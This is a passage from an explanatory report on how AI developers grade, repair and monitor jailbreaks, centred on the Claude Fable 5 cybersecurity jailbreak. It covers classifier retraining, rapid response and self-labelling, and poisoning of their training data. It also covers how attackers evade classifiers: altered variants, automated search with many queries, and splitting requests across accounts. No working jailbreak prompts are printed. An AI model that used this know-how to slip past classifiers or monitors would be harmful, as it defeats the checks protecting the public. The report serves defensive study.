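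One drawback of the margin is that it produces many bypasses that do little harm but look much like serious ones from outside. In both cases, the model answers something its classifier was supposed to block. A developer with a wide margin should therefore expect more false alarms about jailbreaks and needs a quick way to tell them from serious reports.

After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour the report described, which resembles everyday coding work. The classifier now interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, though Anthropic has not said by how much. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so most people still get an answer.

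Anthropic intends to refine the classifier so that it separates misuse from legitimate work more accurately. It did the same for biology, launching Fable 5 with a very broad classifier and narrowing it later. The alternative, according to Anthropic, was to hold the model back for weeks or months. A fast repair may therefore come in two stages, a broad block within days or weeks and a more precise one later. Measuring only the time to the first stage understates the repair's effect on legitimate users, because the classifier keeps blocking some of their work until the second.

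### What a 99% block rate covers

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 69 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. Even so, Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker.

Variants of the technique matter more. The 99% figure describes a test on one known method, and anyone who learns that a method no longer works has a reason to change it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the classifier stops 99% of attempts with the original method and half of the attempts with altered versions. If nine attackers in ten alter it, the classifier stops only 55% of attempts overall:

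0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 50% ≈ 55%

Altered versions have often worked in the past, as they did after OpenAI blocked most of the popular ChatGPT prompts in 2023.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this repair works against more than the reported method. Anthropic describes the new classifier as aimed at the behaviour in the report, which suggests that its decisions depend more on what the user is getting than on how the request is phrased. The extra false positives are also a sign that it flags a whole type of task, since a classifier that had only memorised Amazon's prompts would seldom interrupt ordinary debugging. A direct test would have people who know the technique try to vary it, and would report the block rate on variants that the developer had kept out of training. Anthropic has published no such figure. FAR.AI's tests in mid-July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but they used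 combinations of other techniques.

### Grading how severe a jailbreak is

Much of the trouble in June came from the lack of any agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity, on which it had been working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, has five levels: none (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes:

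| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already do as much | The model works at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

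The grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. People can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it because a single answer is dangerous enough, such as one revealing a new and critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another open finding.

Capability gain counts for more than the other axes, because a score of zero there ends the calculation at CJS-0. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

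If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were sound, the Amazon finding would probably score zero on capability gain too, and nobody would need to consider how easy it was to find or use. The result would then depend almost entirely on the comparison with weaker models. Gleave welcomes the draft but objects that developers generally grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by rules they don't publish, and have an incentive to play down what they find. Gleave and his co-author, Rich Barton-Cooper, want an independent body to do the grading.

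Because the scale measures capability gain against existing tools, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be rated less severe if a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards. The lower rating would fairly reflect the extra risk that one jailbreak adds. But if every developer reasoned this way, the weakest safeguards would become the standard for all of them.

Publishing a jailbreak raises its score on the discoverability axis to the maximum, while keeping it quiet lowers the score. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it could tempt a researcher whose report has gone unanswered to publish to force a fix. Gleave and Barton-Cooper mention that some researchers already do this when reporting channels fail.

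CNAS had proposed four axes of its own in June. Three roughly match axes in Anthropic's draft: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain it. The fourth, depth, has no direct counterpart there. It describes whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange, over a longer conversation, or while the model carries out a long task by itself. AISI needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 for a single exchange and days to jailbreak it for agentic work, which a serious cyberattack is likely to need.

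In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The clearest change since July is that an association of competitors is proposing the scale, which gives it a better chance of becoming a common standard than one from a single company that had just been in a dispute over severity.

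Ferreira likens the Forum's proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS score helps a team decide which flaw to fix first, but it doesn't set a deadline. Companies and governments set deadlines in their own rules.

### Deadlines

Anthropic's July draft sets no response times either. The company had made one promise in June, to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to cause devastating harm to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

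The promise covers very few cases, and its deadline runs only from when a jailbreak is confirmed. In the Fable 5 case, the company and its partners took about two weeks to review the evidence, so such a deadline could have excluded most of the delay. A deadline that runs from the report would include that time, but might push a developer to deploy a poorly tested classifier.

In traditional software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually keeps it secret for a few months while the company prepares a fix, and then publishes. Gleave proposes a similar limited period of secrecy for jailbreaks, along with published figures on how long each model's repairs take. A few months may be too long for a model that runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer can replace a classifier for everyone at once and doesn't have to wait for customers to install a patch, as software companies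 do.

### Why no repair can be the last

Developers and outside analysts agree that a government could not get a model that nobody can jailbreak, even if it demanded one. Anthropic thinks complete robustness is probably impossible for any AI model, and it expected people to find more jailbreaks of Fable 5 even after the repair.

CNAS explains that a safeguard based on machine learning estimates the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests from a limited set of examples. Better examples improve the estimate, but no model generalises perfectly to requests unlike those examples, so the safeguard will always accept some harmful ones. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

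Nobody could verify that a model met such a demand either. Even if 198,000 independent attempts had all failed, testers could be 95% confident only that the true success rate for attempts like theirs was below about one in 66,000.

A developer can always lower the success rate of jailbreaks by widening the safety margin, but taken far enough, this produces a model that answers nothing on the subject. CNAS concludes that defences can make jailbreaks rare and hard to produce, and that policy should depend on how much risk a particular jailbreak creates. The government accepted something close to this when it lifted the controls, since Anthropic said openly on the same day that it expected further jailbreaks.

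### How long other repairs have taken

Few cases other than Fable 5 can be timed, partly because many reports never enter a system that would record them. Gleave says that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute Google's argument because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

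OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has fixed, so outsiders can't learn how long the fixes took. Since the events of June, Anthropic has also run an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing such an agreement, and researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. If people use the programme, it should produce more repairs with known dates.

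For now, the public cases look like this:

| Case | Reported or made public | Repaired | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular ChatGPT prompts | From January 2023 | Most failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 | About 5 to 10 months for the earliest |
| Universal jailbreak reported to xAI (now SpaceXAI) | October 2025 | The reporter had received only an automated reply by August 2026 | Unknown, possibly over 9 months |
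| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor | Before May 2026 | Still worked on the new model in May 2026 | Not repaired when tested |
| Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 | Between June 9 and 12, 2026 (probable) | Fix announced June 30, 2026 | 18 to 21 days |

Only the Fable 5 case has fairly precise dates for both the report and the repair. The 2023 prompts circulated on forums, and nobody can say when OpenAI first noticed them. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but the company may have fixed the problem without telling him. In the DeepSeek case, *Security Stress Test* shows that a new model doesn't necessarily fix the old one's weaknesses, even when they are public.

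We can't infer a typical repair time from the table. Three weeks may be unusually fast, because Anthropic had the government's full attention and was losing business every day its best model stayed offline. It may also be slow for a company with Anthropic's resources, since a routine repair wouldn't require negotiating with officials. The longer cases suggest that repair times vary most with whether the developer reads the report and decides to act on it, before any engineering starts.

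## Retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks

Once a developer decides to act on a jailbreak, retraining can be quick. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives 30 to 40 minutes for training a new classifier and one to two hours for evaluating it, though deployment can add days. Getting enough correctly labelled examples of jailbreaks that have just appeared is harder. Piet and colleagues have the classifier itself label new traffic. Other developers start from a few confirmed jailbreaks and have a language model write many more like them.

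### Letting the classifier label its own traffic

Piet and colleagues tested self-labelling on their dated prompts from 2023. The method has four steps:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the team trains a classifier on them.
2. The classifier screens the next week's prompts, and the team records each verdict as that prompt's label.
3. The team adds these prompts and labels to all the earlier data and trains a new classifier on the whole set.
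4. The new classifier takes over for the following week, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the classifier retrained this way caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, while one that the team never retrained caught 95.8%. A classifier that the team retrained every week with correct human labels for every prompt also caught 99.7%, so human labelling after the first month added nothing measurable. The team ran this comparison ten times, and the results hardly varied.

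Self-labelling did much worse when people labelled only the first week. The classifier then couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1% at all. At looser limits, it caught these shares of jailbreaks:

| Retraining | Own labels, 0.3% false positives | Human labels, 0.3% false positives | Own labels, 1% false positives | Human labels, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 97.3% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
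| Monthly | 95.6% | 99.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Bimonthly | 95.5% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Never | 95.5% | – | 98.0% | – |

At the 0.3% limit, monthly and bimonthly retraining did almost no better than no retraining. At the 1% limit, all three schedules did worse than no retraining. The team ran each test only once, so a gap of about a point could be chance. But with human labels the classifier stayed at 99.6% or better on every schedule, which suggests that the classifier's own labels were the problem. The dataset has only about 90 jailbreaks per week, and a classifier trained on so few makes mistakes that end up in the next classifier's training data.

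Starting with a full month of labels also meant that how often the classifier was retrained mattered less. Classifiers that started this way and then retrained on their own labels caught 99.7% of the final month's jailbreaks, whether they retrained weekly or monthly.

Retraining on everything costs more as the data accumulate, so the team tried keeping only the prompts the classifier was least sure about. At a 1% false positive rate, the classifier caught 99.8% of jailbreaks when retrained on all the data, 97.8% with half and 96.8% with a tenth. Without any retraining, it caught 98.0%. The classifier is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least sure about, so keeping only those concentrates the labelling errors in the training data.

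Bad labels may not be the whole explanation. Sangfor, whose classifier is described in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tried something similar with examples whose labels it had checked. When it trained only on examples that were hard for its current classifier, F1 fell by eight or nine points on both threats it tested. Most of the hard examples for a given threat had the same label, so a classifier trained on them alone predicted that label too often. Easy examples seem worth keeping in the training set even when the classifier learns nothing new from them.

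Self-labelling also helped less with classifiers that need less computing. A model about a third of the size improved only from 93.5% to 94.6% at the 1% limit, and a version with only its final layer trained got slightly worse. With human labels, both caught at least 99.7%. A developer who uses a small classifier to save computing may therefore have to spend more on labelling.

### Why the drift has to be gradual

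Self-labelling works only while the current classifier labels nearly all of the next batch correctly. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) analysed when to expect this and tested the method on photographs of American high-school seniors, which a classifier had to sort by gender. A classifier trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 98% accurate on that period and 75% accurate on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own labels for the later pictures raised its accuracy on them to only 77%. Retraining it in steps through the decades between raised that accuracy to 84%.

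For simple linear classifiers, they proved a limit on how much worse one round of self-labelling can make things:

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

The loss penalises examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right. ρ is roughly the furthest any example moves between rounds, and 1/R is the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the examples. α* is the loss of the best possible classifier on the new data. If examples move by half the margin, the first term is four times the old loss. As the movement approaches the full margin, the limit grows without bound, so it is no longer useful as a guarantee.

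Errors can also build up over many small steps. Kumar and colleagues constructed a case in which the loss doubles every two rounds, so a loss of 1% would reach 50% within 14 rounds, or about three months of weekly retraining. Nothing like this happened in the 2023 data. The theory shows what can go wrong, but it is much too pessimistic to predict how well a real jailbreak classifier will perform.

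Self-labelling in steps needs the examples themselves to change gradually, not just their proportions. It did not help when Kumar and colleagues slowly mixed more of the final images into the data, because each new image was as unfamiliar as if they had all arrived at once. A new jailbreak family could spread in the same way. Its share of jailbreaks might grow smoothly from 1% to 10%, but its prompts would be as unfamiliar to the classifier at the end as at the start.

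Much of the drift in the 2023 data also came from changes in which prompts were popular. Self-labelling worked because the first month's classifier already recognised almost all of them. By contrast, Piet and colleagues' retrained classifier flagged about one in ten of the automated attacks they tested separately. If those attacks had appeared in real traffic, the classifier would have labelled the rest as harmless, and retraining on those labels could have made it more confident in its mistakes.

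### Generating variants from a few examples

Rapid response starts with a jailbreak that somebody, or a separate and slower check, has already confirmed works, so the old classifier doesn't need to recognise it. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), the developer then asks a language model to describe the strategy behind the example and write new prompts that use it for other harmful requests. *Rapid Response* calls this jailbreak proliferation. The developer fine-tunes an existing input classifier on the original example, the generated variants and a set of harmless requests, then resets the blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

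The team tested this on six kinds of jailbreak, including encodings, many-shot prompting and multi-turn escalation, and used the classifier to protect three language models. After the classifier trained on variants of just one example of each kind, the average success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell more than 240-fold. For altered versions that the team kept out of training, it fell more than 15-fold.

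The 240-fold figure rests on very few successful attacks. The team ran each kind of jailbreak on 100 test requests per model, about 1,700 attempts in all, excluding one combination that never worked. Even if every attempt had originally succeeded, a 240-fold reduction would leave only about seven successes. A few more would change the ratio a lot, so it is safer to conclude that the classifier blocked nearly all jailbreaks of the kinds it had seen. The 15-fold figure is more relevant to a deployed system, since people change a prompt once it stops working.

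Most of the benefit came from the generated variants. When the team repeated the single example many times instead, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each kind, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

Peng and colleagues compared fine-tuning with four other defences. In one, a language model wrote text-matching rules to block the example jailbreaks without blocking known harmless prompts. These rules also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on the altered versions. They might work as a stopgap for a few hours while a new classifier trains.

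Some of these results are probably optimistic, because Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance and nobody was adapting attacks to the new classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know about rapid response might design jailbreaks to exploit it. The method also starts only after a jailbreak has worked at least once and the developer has noticed, so the researchers consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where one answer could cause serious harm.

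### Rapid response in use

Anthropic adopted the method for its classifiers in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company says it aims to strengthen them against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, depending on how serious the jailbreak is. In its safeguards report, it estimates that adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, and that responding to attacks that expose a more basic weakness may take weeks or months. The Fable 5 repair a year later took about three weeks, including talks with the government.

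Anthropic also tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming, split into an older and a newer half. After it trained a classifier on variants of the older prompts, the success rate of the newer ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than Peng and colleagues' because people wrote the prompts and the classifier was tested on later attempts. But the newer prompts came from the same red-teaming effort, and their writers were trying to beat the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the new one.

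The best evidence from a running service comes from Sangfor. When its security staff confirm a new threat, they collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and an automated check sends back any that are malformed or wrongly labelled. The current classifier classifies each remaining prompt eight times. The system keeps every prompt with wrong or uncertain results, along with some of the easy ones, and trains a new classifier on these and all the prompts kept from earlier rounds.

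A round takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time. The company previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats. The other was a jailbreak in a less-used language. The system failed on it twice because the models that generated the training data were weak in that language, and staff then took over.

The improvements carried over to prompts from outside Sangfor's traffic. On three sets that the researchers reproduced from published jailbreaks, F1 scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97. But the system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it would not have helped against a jailbreak spread over a long conversation.

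Other projects try to find new jailbreaks without waiting for reports. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a classifier with a program that keeps generating new attacks and trains the classifier on them. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, more than any other classifier in the comparison. How useful that is depends on how many harmless prompts it flags. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches public datasets and new research papers for jailbreaks, weekly or monthly, and adds them to reference collections. Collections like these are easy to update but can cover only published jailbreaks.

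### What retraining can break

A classifier that has just learned to block a jailbreak may start blocking harmless requests that resemble it. In Anthropic's test of rapid response, the new classifier's false positive rate on advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects that adding more harmless biology to the training data would probably lower the rate. The classifier it trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5 also blocked some harmless requests from programmers.

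Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals, but their test may have been too easy. Its harmless prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples. As the team points out, some of the good result could come from the classifier fitting that collection.

If every prompt in classical Chinese in the training data were harmful, the classifier would learn to block classical Chinese. Sangfor addresses this by generating harmless prompts that look like the attack. For a new jailbreak technique, the company applies the same disguise to harmless requests. For a new harmful subject such as gambling, all the harmless examples are about that subject, for instance requests for advice on how to stop.

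Retraining can make a classifier flag fewer harmless requests. On role-play, it cut false positives from 67% to 1.7% without lowering the share of harmful requests caught. On gambling, it raised the share caught from 43% to 99% and cut false positives from 18% to 1.5%. Retraining can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other if the original classifier was unfamiliar with the material.

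Retraining can also make a classifier worse at recognising older jailbreaks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of updating a small classifier on new jailbreaks. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's parameters, while LoRA trains a small number of added ones. Both versions learned to catch nearly all of the new jailbreaks. On the ordinary prompts the classifier had handled before, LoRA kept an F1 score of 85%, against 80% for full fine-tuning.

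The 80% may be worse than it sounds. The test contained 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. Calculated in the usual way, with unsafe prompts as the ones to catch, the F1 score of a classifier that flagged every single prompt would be

F1 = 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) ≈ 80.3%

The updates used only jailbreaks and no harmless examples, so full fine-tuning may have produced a classifier that blocks almost everything. That would explain why it caught every new jailbreak. The published scores don't prove this, but a developer who saw them should check the false positive rate first.

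Yang and colleagues also updated one classifier on ten kinds of jailbreak in turn, and it caught 98% to 100% of the jailbreaks on average. But they tested each kind right after training on it, so it is unclear whether the classifier still caught the first kind after the tenth update.

Sangfor did run that sort of test, training each new version from the same base model on data from every round so far. On the first new threat, classical-Chinese prompts, the F1 score was 96.7 after the round that introduced it and 96.2 five rounds later. Scores on six general benchmarks ended level with or above those of the original version, although one dipped by about three points in between. Piet and colleagues also retrain on all past data, and they note that this could become too expensive after several years. Sangfor slows the growth of its training data by keeping only 50% to 70% of the prompts it generates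 in each round.

### Protecting the training data

Both methods train on text that outsiders supply. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, showed that an attacker who gets a small amount of manipulated text into the training data for rapid response can make the new classifier miss jailbreaks or block harmless requests that the attacker chooses. Before publishing, they told the developers they thought might be affected.

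One defence is to screen each reported jailbreak before generating variants from it. Huang and colleagues used a language model as the screen, and it missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports, including almost a quarter of the hardest kind to spot. It also wrongly rejected 3.8% of genuine reports. Losing those does fairly little harm, because a developer needs only a few good examples of each jailbreak, so a strict screen would make sense. Discarding a suspicious report is also safer than trying to clean it. When the poisoned reports that the screen caught were cleaned, 35% had nothing left and 56% still had traces of the manipulation.

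Developers can also change the model that writes the variants. When Huang and colleagues used a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input, the attack no longer caused false positives on one subject. However, they warn that they had fixed their attacks in advance, and that attackers who adapt have beaten this model and several detectors in other studies.

Sangfor's staff must confirm every threat before a round begins, a step the company has kept to make the system harder to poison. This may not be enough, because a poisoned report can look like a genuine jailbreak. The company also checks whether each generated prompt labelled harmful really is harmful, which could catch more. Huang and colleagues did not test this kind of defence.

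Self-labelling is more exposed to manipulation in one respect, because every user who sends a prompt contributes to the training data. Piet and colleagues did not test attempts to mislead the classifier this way. A developer could limit how much any one account contributes and keep a set of test prompts out of the pipeline. If the classifier's performance on that set drops after a round of retraining, the new training data are the first thing to check.

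### Checks before release

The problems above suggest what a developer should test before a retrained classifier replaces the old one:

| Check | What to test | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| The new jailbreak | Examples and altered versions kept out of training | Peng and colleagues test on altered versions |
| Older jailbreaks | Every family that earlier versions covered | Sangfor allows a drop of no more than five F1 points |
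| Ordinary requests | The false positive rate on recent real traffic, after resetting the threshold | Peng and colleagues keep the refusal rate level |
| Harmless requests that resemble the jailbreak | The same style or subject, without the harmful aim | Anthropic tests on advanced biology questions |
| Training data | Where the examples came from, and a sample of the generated ones | Sangfor's staff confirm each threat |
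| Deliberate evasion | New attempts by red-teamers against the new version | Anthropic runs a bug bounty |

Sangfor has turned the first two checks into a fixed rule. It releases a new version if the F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than five points. If the score is below 90, the system generates new training data. In all other cases, it runs an extra round of training aimed at the remaining errors. After two failures, a person takes over.

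A rule like this prevents a rushed release, but a classifier can have a high F1 score and still wrongly flag many harmless prompts. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a classifier that caught every harmful one and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would score 95.2 and pass. The company also compares each version only with the one before, so the score on an old threat could in principle fall 30 points over six rounds without ever exceeding the five-point allowance. Sangfor's actual losses were much smaller, but also comparing each version with the best earlier score would catch gradual declines.

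Anthropic keeps a collection of successful attacks from its bug bounty to compare classifiers. Before a release in 2025, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, against 93.1% for the earlier system. Anthropic also applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 test prompts, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of these. This second test covers many techniques but few subjects, so it would be less likely to reveal a kind of biology question that the classifiers miss.

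The tests also need to be large enough. If the limit on false positives is 0.1%, a classifier exactly at the limit should produce about one false positive on 1,000 harmless requests, and a classifier twice as bad should produce about two, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. With 50,000 requests, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which are easy to tell apart. Tests on older jailbreaks need to be large for the same reason. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 test prompts for each kind, and even a classifier that caught all 50 could be missing nearly 6% of that kind.

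A retrained classifier that does well on stored prompts still needs new red-teaming. In the malware research described earlier, a test on old samples would have missed the loss of resistance to evasion. Training and evaluation take a few hours, but red-teaming takes longer, so a developer facing an urgent jailbreak may have to release the classifier first and continue testing afterwards.

If a round of retraining goes wrong, the developer needs to be able to revert quickly. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model, so it can discard a bad round and return to the previous classifier without carrying over any of the damage. The old classifier would still miss the jailbreak that prompted the update, so reverting makes sense only if the new version's faults are worse.

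## Monitoring for jailbreaks the classifier misses

Developers test the classifier before release on jailbreaks they already have. After release, people send other jailbreaks, and the classifier records any it misses as harmless requests.

Staff can find some of the missed jailbreaks by reading the requests that scored just below the classifier's blocking threshold. But an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak may score as low as ordinary traffic. On three language models, Tehabsim and colleagues' probe gave nearly every prompt in one jailbreak family a lower score than the highest-scoring 5% of harmless prompts.

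Reading unflagged requests at random is too slow a way to find missed jailbreaks. In the earlier example of a service that receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 jailbreaks a day, the classifier misses 42 jailbreaks, so reviewers would have to read about 24,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find each one.

False positives are much easier to notice than missed jailbreaks, because they annoy users. When a biology classifier sends a Fable 5 user to a weaker model, the user can see it happen, and Anthropic asks for feedback on its safeguards. Users don't complain when they get an answer the classifier should have blocked. A developer who adjusts a classifier mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

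To find jailbreaks the classifier missed, a defender needs evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier's output. This evidence can come from the main model's answers, patterns over many requests, people outside the company, or tests with new jailbreaks.

### Testing a wrapper on other requests

Piet and colleagues built a monitor that starts from the answers, and call the method active monitoring. It has three steps:

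1. A moderation tool reads the main model's answers and picks out the harmful ones.
2. A language model takes the prompt behind each harmful answer and separates the wrapper from the request inside it.
3. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, one at a time, sends them to a test model, and checks whether the answers are harmful.

The team considered using its trained classifier for the first step, but then the monitor would never have examined the jailbreaks that the classifier missed. The first step also limits the number of calls to a language model, since each prompt that passes it needs about eleven more.

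Each of the ten test requests asks for a different kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm. The monitor counts the kinds that appear in the answers and reports a jailbreak if it finds at least five. Counting kinds instead of harmful answers helps it exclude single-purpose jailbreaks. If the original prompt was a long story written for one request, the test model often ignores the new request and continues the story. All ten answers may then be harmful in the same way, so the monitor counts only one kind.

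On the 2023 dataset, active monitoring detected 95.9% of effective jailbreaks (those that drew a harmful answer) at a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The lower figure matters less because many of the other attempts failed or contained only a mild request.

The monitor did less well on the two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset. It detected 51% of the successful prompts of the first kind and 79% of the second, while the trained classifier flagged only 10% and 14%. Piet and colleagues attribute the monitor's misses to its second step, which has trouble isolating the wrapper when part of a prompt is nonsense. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the monitor did worse on the first kind, which usually produces readable text.

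The team also checked how many of the retrained classifier's misses the monitor would find. Of those misses, 57% got a harmful answer, and active monitoring would detect three quarters of these. But at a 1% false positive rate, the classifier missed only 0.2% of roughly 3,500 jailbreaks, or about seven. So there were probably only four harmful answers, of which the monitor would have found three. The tests on automated attacks are better evidence because they used 2,800 prompts, although the team made all of these from 56 attack strings.

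Piet and colleagues report that the monitor's performance stayed constant over the ten months, but its parts can still go out of date. The moderation tool is a fixed classifier and may not recognise a harmful answer written in code. The test model was Mistral 7B, a small open model, which produced little or no text when a wrapper nearly filled its context window. Many-shot prompts would probably cause the same problem. A small model may also fail to decode an encoded request, in which case the monitor would wrongly clear the request. A developer could avoid some of these gaps by using its main model for the third step, at a higher cost.

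### Why a 1% false positive rate suits human review

On a service with a million harmless requests a day, automatic blocking at a 1% false positive rate would refuse 10,000 of them. It would also be slow, because the user would have to wait for the main model to write an answer and then for the monitor to run ten more tests. If staff review the flags instead, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but the user notices nothing.

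Jailbreaks that the classifier blocks never reach the main model, so only the 42 it misses could produce harmful answers. If active monitoring detected half of those, staff would find about 21 jailbreaks among 10,000 false alarms, or one in every 480 flags. That is 50 times the rate they would find by reading requests at random. But at a minute per flag, reviewing them all would occupy more than 20 people full time.

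Grouping the flags by wrapper would save much of this work, because staff could judge each wrapper once, however many people used it. They also don't need to catch every use. Piet and colleagues argue that if the monitor misses an effective jailbreak the first time, it will probably detect a later use as the jailbreak spreads. This doesn't work for a wrapper that somebody uses only twice.

There are two main kinds of false alarm. Some are ordinary prompts whose answers contain words such as "wound" or "abuse", which the moderation tool wrongly flags. Others are openly harmful requests that the test model answers without a jailbreak. Reviewers can dismiss the first kind quickly, and may want to know about the second anyway.

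Human review also protects the training data. If a developer retrained its classifier on the monitor's flags without checking them, nearly all the new "jailbreaks" in this example would be harmless requests. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts confirm a new type of jailbreak first and then add examples of it to the training data.

### Patterns over many requests and accounts

Cross-request monitoring can detect a jailbreak even when the prompt that works looks harmless, because people seldom succeed on the first attempt. In Gray Swan's November competition, 2.8% of messages succeeded, so there were about 35 failures for every success, and more than 300 for the most resistant model. Some of these failures were probably refusals by the main model rather than classifier flags, but a developer can record both. A request that gets through right after a series of blocked ones is a much better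 candidate for review than one chosen at random.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that automated search beat two deployed classifiers for a few hundred dollars each but needed hundreds of thousands of queries. Defenders can watch for such large numbers of queries. AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough against these attacks, and recommends monitoring that combines evidence from many interactions.

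The accounts in that test were exempt from bans, but AISI expects that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The test therefore measured the classifiers alone, and the complete service would have been harder to attack. AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the result before publishing, and both have since developed specific countermeasures.

The simplest form of cross-request monitoring counts the flags on each account. Suppose someone sends 20 harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Over 30 days, that person would average 0.6 flags. If the flags were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 2,500, and the chance of ten or more about 1 in a billion.

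False positives cluster on particular people. A novelist or a security engineer may trigger the classifier every week, because ordinary work in those jobs can look like misuse. A business account may carry requests from thousands of customers, so its number of flags is weak evidence about any one of them. It is therefore better to review an account with many flags than to ban it automatically.

Rate limits slow down an automated search. If a search needed 500,000 requests and the limit were 1,000 a day, one account would take 500 days. The developer would probably have replaced the classifier by then, and the attacker might have to start again. But business customers need much higher limits, so the same limit can't apply to everyone.

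Bans penalise repeated failed jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who get around the company's safeguards may lose access to its systems. The easier it is to open another account, the less effective a ban is. Identity checks make this harder, but they also burden legitimate users.

All three measures get weaker when an attacker spreads requests, or parts of one harmful project, over many accounts, since each account may stay below the limits. The defender then has to link the accounts, for example through payment details or nearly identical prompts.

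Jailbreaks are harder to detect when each account makes few attempts. Someone who develops a jailbreak may trigger hundreds of flags, but someone who copies the finished prompt from a forum may trigger none. If many people copy it, the AI developer can look for the same new wrapper on unrelated accounts. Harmless prompt templates also spread this way, so the AI developer would still need to test whether the wrapper works as a jailbreak, as active monitoring does. If one careful person uses it once or twice, there may be no pattern to find.

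### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

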